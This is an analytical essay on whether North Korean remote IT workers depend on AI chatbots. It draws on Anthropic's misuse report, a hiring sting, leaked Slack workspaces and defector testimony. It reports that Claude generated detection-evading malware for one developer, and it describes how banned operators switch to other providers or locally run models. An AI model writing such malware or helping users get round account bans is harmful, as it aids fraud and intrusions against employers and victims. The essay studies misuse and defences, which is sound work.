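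Another case in the August 2025 report shows that a skilled operator can still rely heavily on Claude. Anthropic described a Russian-speaking developer who used Claude to write malware that avoided detection and posed as ordinary programs such as Zoom. Samples appeared on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for checking, within two hours of Claude generating the code. The developer "relied heavily on Claude for implementation", but Anthropic said this person had strong knowledge of the inner workings of Windows and understood assembly, a programming language close to the processor's instructions.

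Anthropic put this case under the heading "No-code malware", as it did with GTG-5004, the ransomware seller it judged unable to write such code. The two were building similar malware with similar help. Anthropic presumably told them apart by the way they asked, since someone who knows the field can name the technique they want and spot a bad answer. Chat records are therefore better evidence of knowledge than of its absence. A few expert questions are good evidence that the user knows the subject, unless they copied them, but hundreds of simple ones could come from an expert saving effort.

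### Three suspected workers on camera

Watching people work avoids much of this problem. *Smile, You're on Camera. Part 2* describes how Eldritch and García set up a fake cryptocurrency company and hired three suspected North Korean developers through a recruiter for the scheme. They gave the developers virtual desktops that recorded nearly every click.

The developers struggled. They searched the web for basics such as how to build an upgradeable smart contract (a blockchain program that its owner can later change), although the company had hired one of them to write smart contracts. At one point they pasted a web address into a field meant for a cryptocurrency wallet address. They couldn't get the free practice currency that developers use for testing, and complained to ChatGPT that "all of them require real money now". They copied ChatGPT's answers into their code editors and left faulty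 code behind. When they didn't understand an assignment, they asked ChatGPT instead of their supposed boss.

One of the three spoke little English and seemed to read from a live translation tool in meetings. In one daily meeting, the tool apparently failed just before his turn, and he got out of speaking by having what looked like a coughing fit. This failure comes closer than anything in Anthropic's report to testing what a worker can do without AI, and it supports the claim that some of these workers can't communicate professionally without it.

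The evidence about programming is harder to interpret. Eldritch and García deliberately cut the network, made the mouse cursor vanish and trapped a worker in an endless series of CAPTCHAs, so even a good programmer would have looked clumsy at times. The recruiter saw the company as another target to rob, which may have left the developers with little reason to write good code. The account covers only three developers and appeared on the blog of the security company whose product recorded them. Nobody tested what they could write without ChatGPT. But sabotage doesn't explain why people hired to build a product had to look up how to begin.

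### One team from the inside

*The Women Behind North Korea's IT Worker Operations* (McKenzie, 2026) reports on a team whose members didn't know an outsider was reading their messages. McKenzie got invitations to two Slack workspaces where the team ran its business. One was for North Koreans only, and the other included the head of an American staffing agency, who McKenzie believes acts as the team's facilitator. A list from August 2026 placed nine active members in Shenyang and Dalian, China.

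The team divides its people into "callers" and "developers". It picks callers for their spoken English and sends them to interviews and client meetings, while developers do the technical work. McKenzie follows a new caller, Jasmine, who had no technical skills and had never been in a job interview. Within days the team gave her a false identity, had her create accounts, and had her meet a client's chief executive. Members had used several ChatGPT conversations to write the identity's biography, including a university, a home address and a timed five-minute introduction for interviews.

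Jasmine only superficially resembles the unskilled worker of the substitution view. She lacked technical skill, but the team didn't expect her to program because developers already working for the same client handled that. She used ChatGPT for her life story.

This division of labor could also explain why Anthropic's sample prompts range from using Outlook to setting up Kafka. If callers ask the first kind of question and developers the second, a provider that has linked their accounts will see both beginners' questions and competent engineering in the same operation. Anthropic wrote of "operators" as if each one did the whole job. If many of the beginners' questions came from callers, they are poor evidence about the developers' skill.

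Another of McKenzie's findings fits the substitution view better. Two operatives billed a client for work on Okta and Auth0, services that handle logins for other companies' software, and one of them told colleagues that he had no experience with Auth0. He had to learn it somehow, and a chatbot is an obvious source. But a capable programmer can pick up a login service from its manual in a few days, and honest contractors sometimes take on work they have to learn as they go. His admission shows a gap in his experience, which is a much smaller problem than being unable to code.

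In July 2022, four months before ChatGPT came out, the team created the workspace it shared with the facilitator, so it may well have been placing people before it had a chatbot. All of this is one researcher's view of one team, and another team might have no callers or no competent developers.

### What former workers describe

People who have left the scheme mostly describe trained programmers. *Far from home* (Kim and Reddy, 2026), the second part of a two-part NK News series from November 2026 based on former workers' experiences, presents overseas IT work as a rare opportunity for "young North Koreans with technical skills".

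Three defectors have given fuller accounts elsewhere. One of them is Anton Koh, whose story was published by To Vima. He passed the exams for an elite middle school that sent students to a top university, trained in software development and went to China soon after graduating. When clients began to insist on live video interviews, Koh paid Western developers to appear in his place, then did all the coding and debugging himself. He said the pandemic and better AI tools had both helped workers like him, who could now use the tools to write résumés in native-level English.

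A second man, who uses the alias Kim Ji-min, told Fortune that he mainly built shopping sites, along with some mobile apps and a healthcare app for a European client. *North Korean operative reveals the inner workings of the IT scam* (Gerut, 2025) reports that he took part for more than a decade, so he began long before chatbots could write software. A third, Jin-su, told the BBC that he mostly worked in teams of ten in which the better English speakers sometimes handled job applications, a looser version of the arrangement McKenzie found. The BBC's *North Korea sent me abroad to be a secret IT worker* adds that he still works in IT and that skills from his years in the scheme helped him settle.

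These accounts make it very hard to believe that North Korean IT workers in general can't code, but they are weaker evidence about the people Anthropic saw in 2025. The defectors learned their trade without AI, and the regime may have lowered its standards once recruits could rely on a chatbot. Workers who can support themselves as programmers may also be more likely to risk leaving, so the testimony may overrepresent skilled workers. Still, Flare's *Inside the North Korean Infiltrator Threat*, a 2026 study with IBM's security researchers, also describes the workers as "skilled IT professionals".

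The workforce is probably a mix of operatives who can program and use AI to work faster, operatives who can't do the job they were hired for, and others, like Jasmine, who were never meant to do it. Anthropic's phrase "complete dependency" may be accurate for some of the people behind its accounts, but it describes the scheme as a whole poorly.

### Dependence on Claude or on any chatbot

If some workers really can't function without AI, defenders might be able to stop them by taking it away, but only if the workers depend on a model that someone can withhold. A worker who needs Claude in particular loses the job when Anthropic closes the account, but if any capable chatbot will do, the ban only delays the worker until they switch to another one.

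Anthropic had evidence only about Claude, but it wrote that its cases probably reflected behavior across all the leading AI models. It also named "Claude and other models" as the reason North Korea no longer needed to give its workers long training. If that is right, workers banned from Claude could have switched to another model.

How much a ban hurts also depends on how soon it comes. Suppose a provider takes 60 days to ban an account, and the worker needs two days to find a replacement. The worker then loses two days in every 62, or about 3 percent of their time. If the ban comes after two days, the worker loses half their time. A skilled worker would lose less in either case, since they could keep working while looking for a replacement.

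### The blocked "Contagious Interview" accounts

"Contagious Interview" is a hacking campaign in which North Koreans pose as employers and send software developers a coding test with malware hidden in it. On 22 October 2024, someone from the campaign created four Claude accounts. Anthropic's automated systems banned two of them before the person had sent any prompts, and the person abandoned the other two without using them.

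The campaign continued, developing new malware and, by Anthropic's own account, compromising more than 140 victims. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team describes a variant of the campaign, discovered in February 2025, in which fake interview websites showed applicants a false camera error and told them to run a "fix" that installed malware. The hackers had also expanded their targets from programmers to include business staff at cryptocurrency companies.

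The block kept the campaign off Claude without stopping it. This doesn't show a ban would fail against people who can't work without AI, because the campaign had probably been running since December 2022 and there is no sign it ever depended on Claude. Anthropic claimed only that it had "potentially" prevented the hackers from improving their operation. The accounts were also easier to detect because they came from internet addresses and domains that other researchers had already tied to North Korea.

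Fake job offers remain a serious danger. *North Korea's $6.36B crypto heist* (Hill and Reddy, 2026) reports that North Korean hackers allegedly used one to compromise an engineer at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance before the record theft there. It doesn't link that theft to Contagious Interview.

### Switching to other models

North Koreans were already using several companies' products when Anthropic announced its bans. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team found that two of the country's hacking groups had obtained ChatGPT accounts, and that one of them, TraderTraitor, also acquired DeepSeek accounts in 2025. DeepSeek is a Chinese company, so a ban by an American company would not affect those accounts.

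Bans haven't kept the workers off ChatGPT either. In early 2025, OpenAI closed dozens of accounts linked to fraudulent employment, yet McKenzie's team was using ChatGPT in 2026, and so were the three developers whom Eldritch and García hired. Those three also had Google's Gemini and the AI coding tool Cursor. In November, Reddy (2026) reported in *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware* that Google had found a suspected North Korean group using AI in intrusions at cryptocurrency organizations in North America and Europe.

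Some models run entirely on the user's own computer, so there is no account for a provider to close. The South Korean security company Genians found that Kimsuky, a North Korean hacking group, had installed several programs for running models this way, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn North Korean hackers are increasingly using AI*. The group could then process documents without sending anything to an outside company. It had also collected software for connecting to commercial AI services, so it hadn't given those up. Kimsuky is separate from the IT workers, but its example shows that North Korea can run models locally.

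A downloadable model would be useful to these workers if it handled ordinary web development about as well as Claude did in mid-2025, which Anthropic says was enough for them to keep their jobs. It wouldn't have to match the best closed models. Once a free model can do that, anyone able to install it will still have AI after their account is closed. The largest downloadable models need far more computing power than a laptop has, but a team can rent it.

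The workers also have fallbacks that need no AI, such as teammates and paid freelancers. A Reuters investigation carried by The Japan Times (November 2023) found North Korean applicants using written scripts for mock interviews.

### What bans can still do

Bans interrupt the work, and investigators can use the banned accounts as leads to others in the same operation. But the scheme has continued despite bans so far. Group-IB, a security company, followed one cluster of invented developers from at least 2021 to March 2026, so the cluster was active before ChatGPT and still active seven months after Anthropic announced its bans. It is not known whether that cluster ever used Claude.

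A ban could also have tested whether the operators depended on Claude, which chat records alone can't establish. If Anthropic had been able to match its closed accounts to employers, it could have checked whether those workers' output fell in the following weeks. A lasting collapse would have been strong evidence that they depended on Claude, but a brief dip would have been harder to interpret, because a skilled programmer and an unskilled one who had switched to ChatGPT might both recover within days.

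Employers can exploit a worker's dependence on AI more easily than AI companies can, because they can ask to see the person work without help. The developer who coughed through his turn to speak would have struggled in an in-person interview, whichever model he was using. This test does little against a trained programmer like Koh, who could do the work and mainly had to hide who he was. It can also miss a team that sends a caller to the interview and gives the job to someone else. Eldritch and García advise remote companies to repeat their background checks after hiring and to include an in-person meeting.
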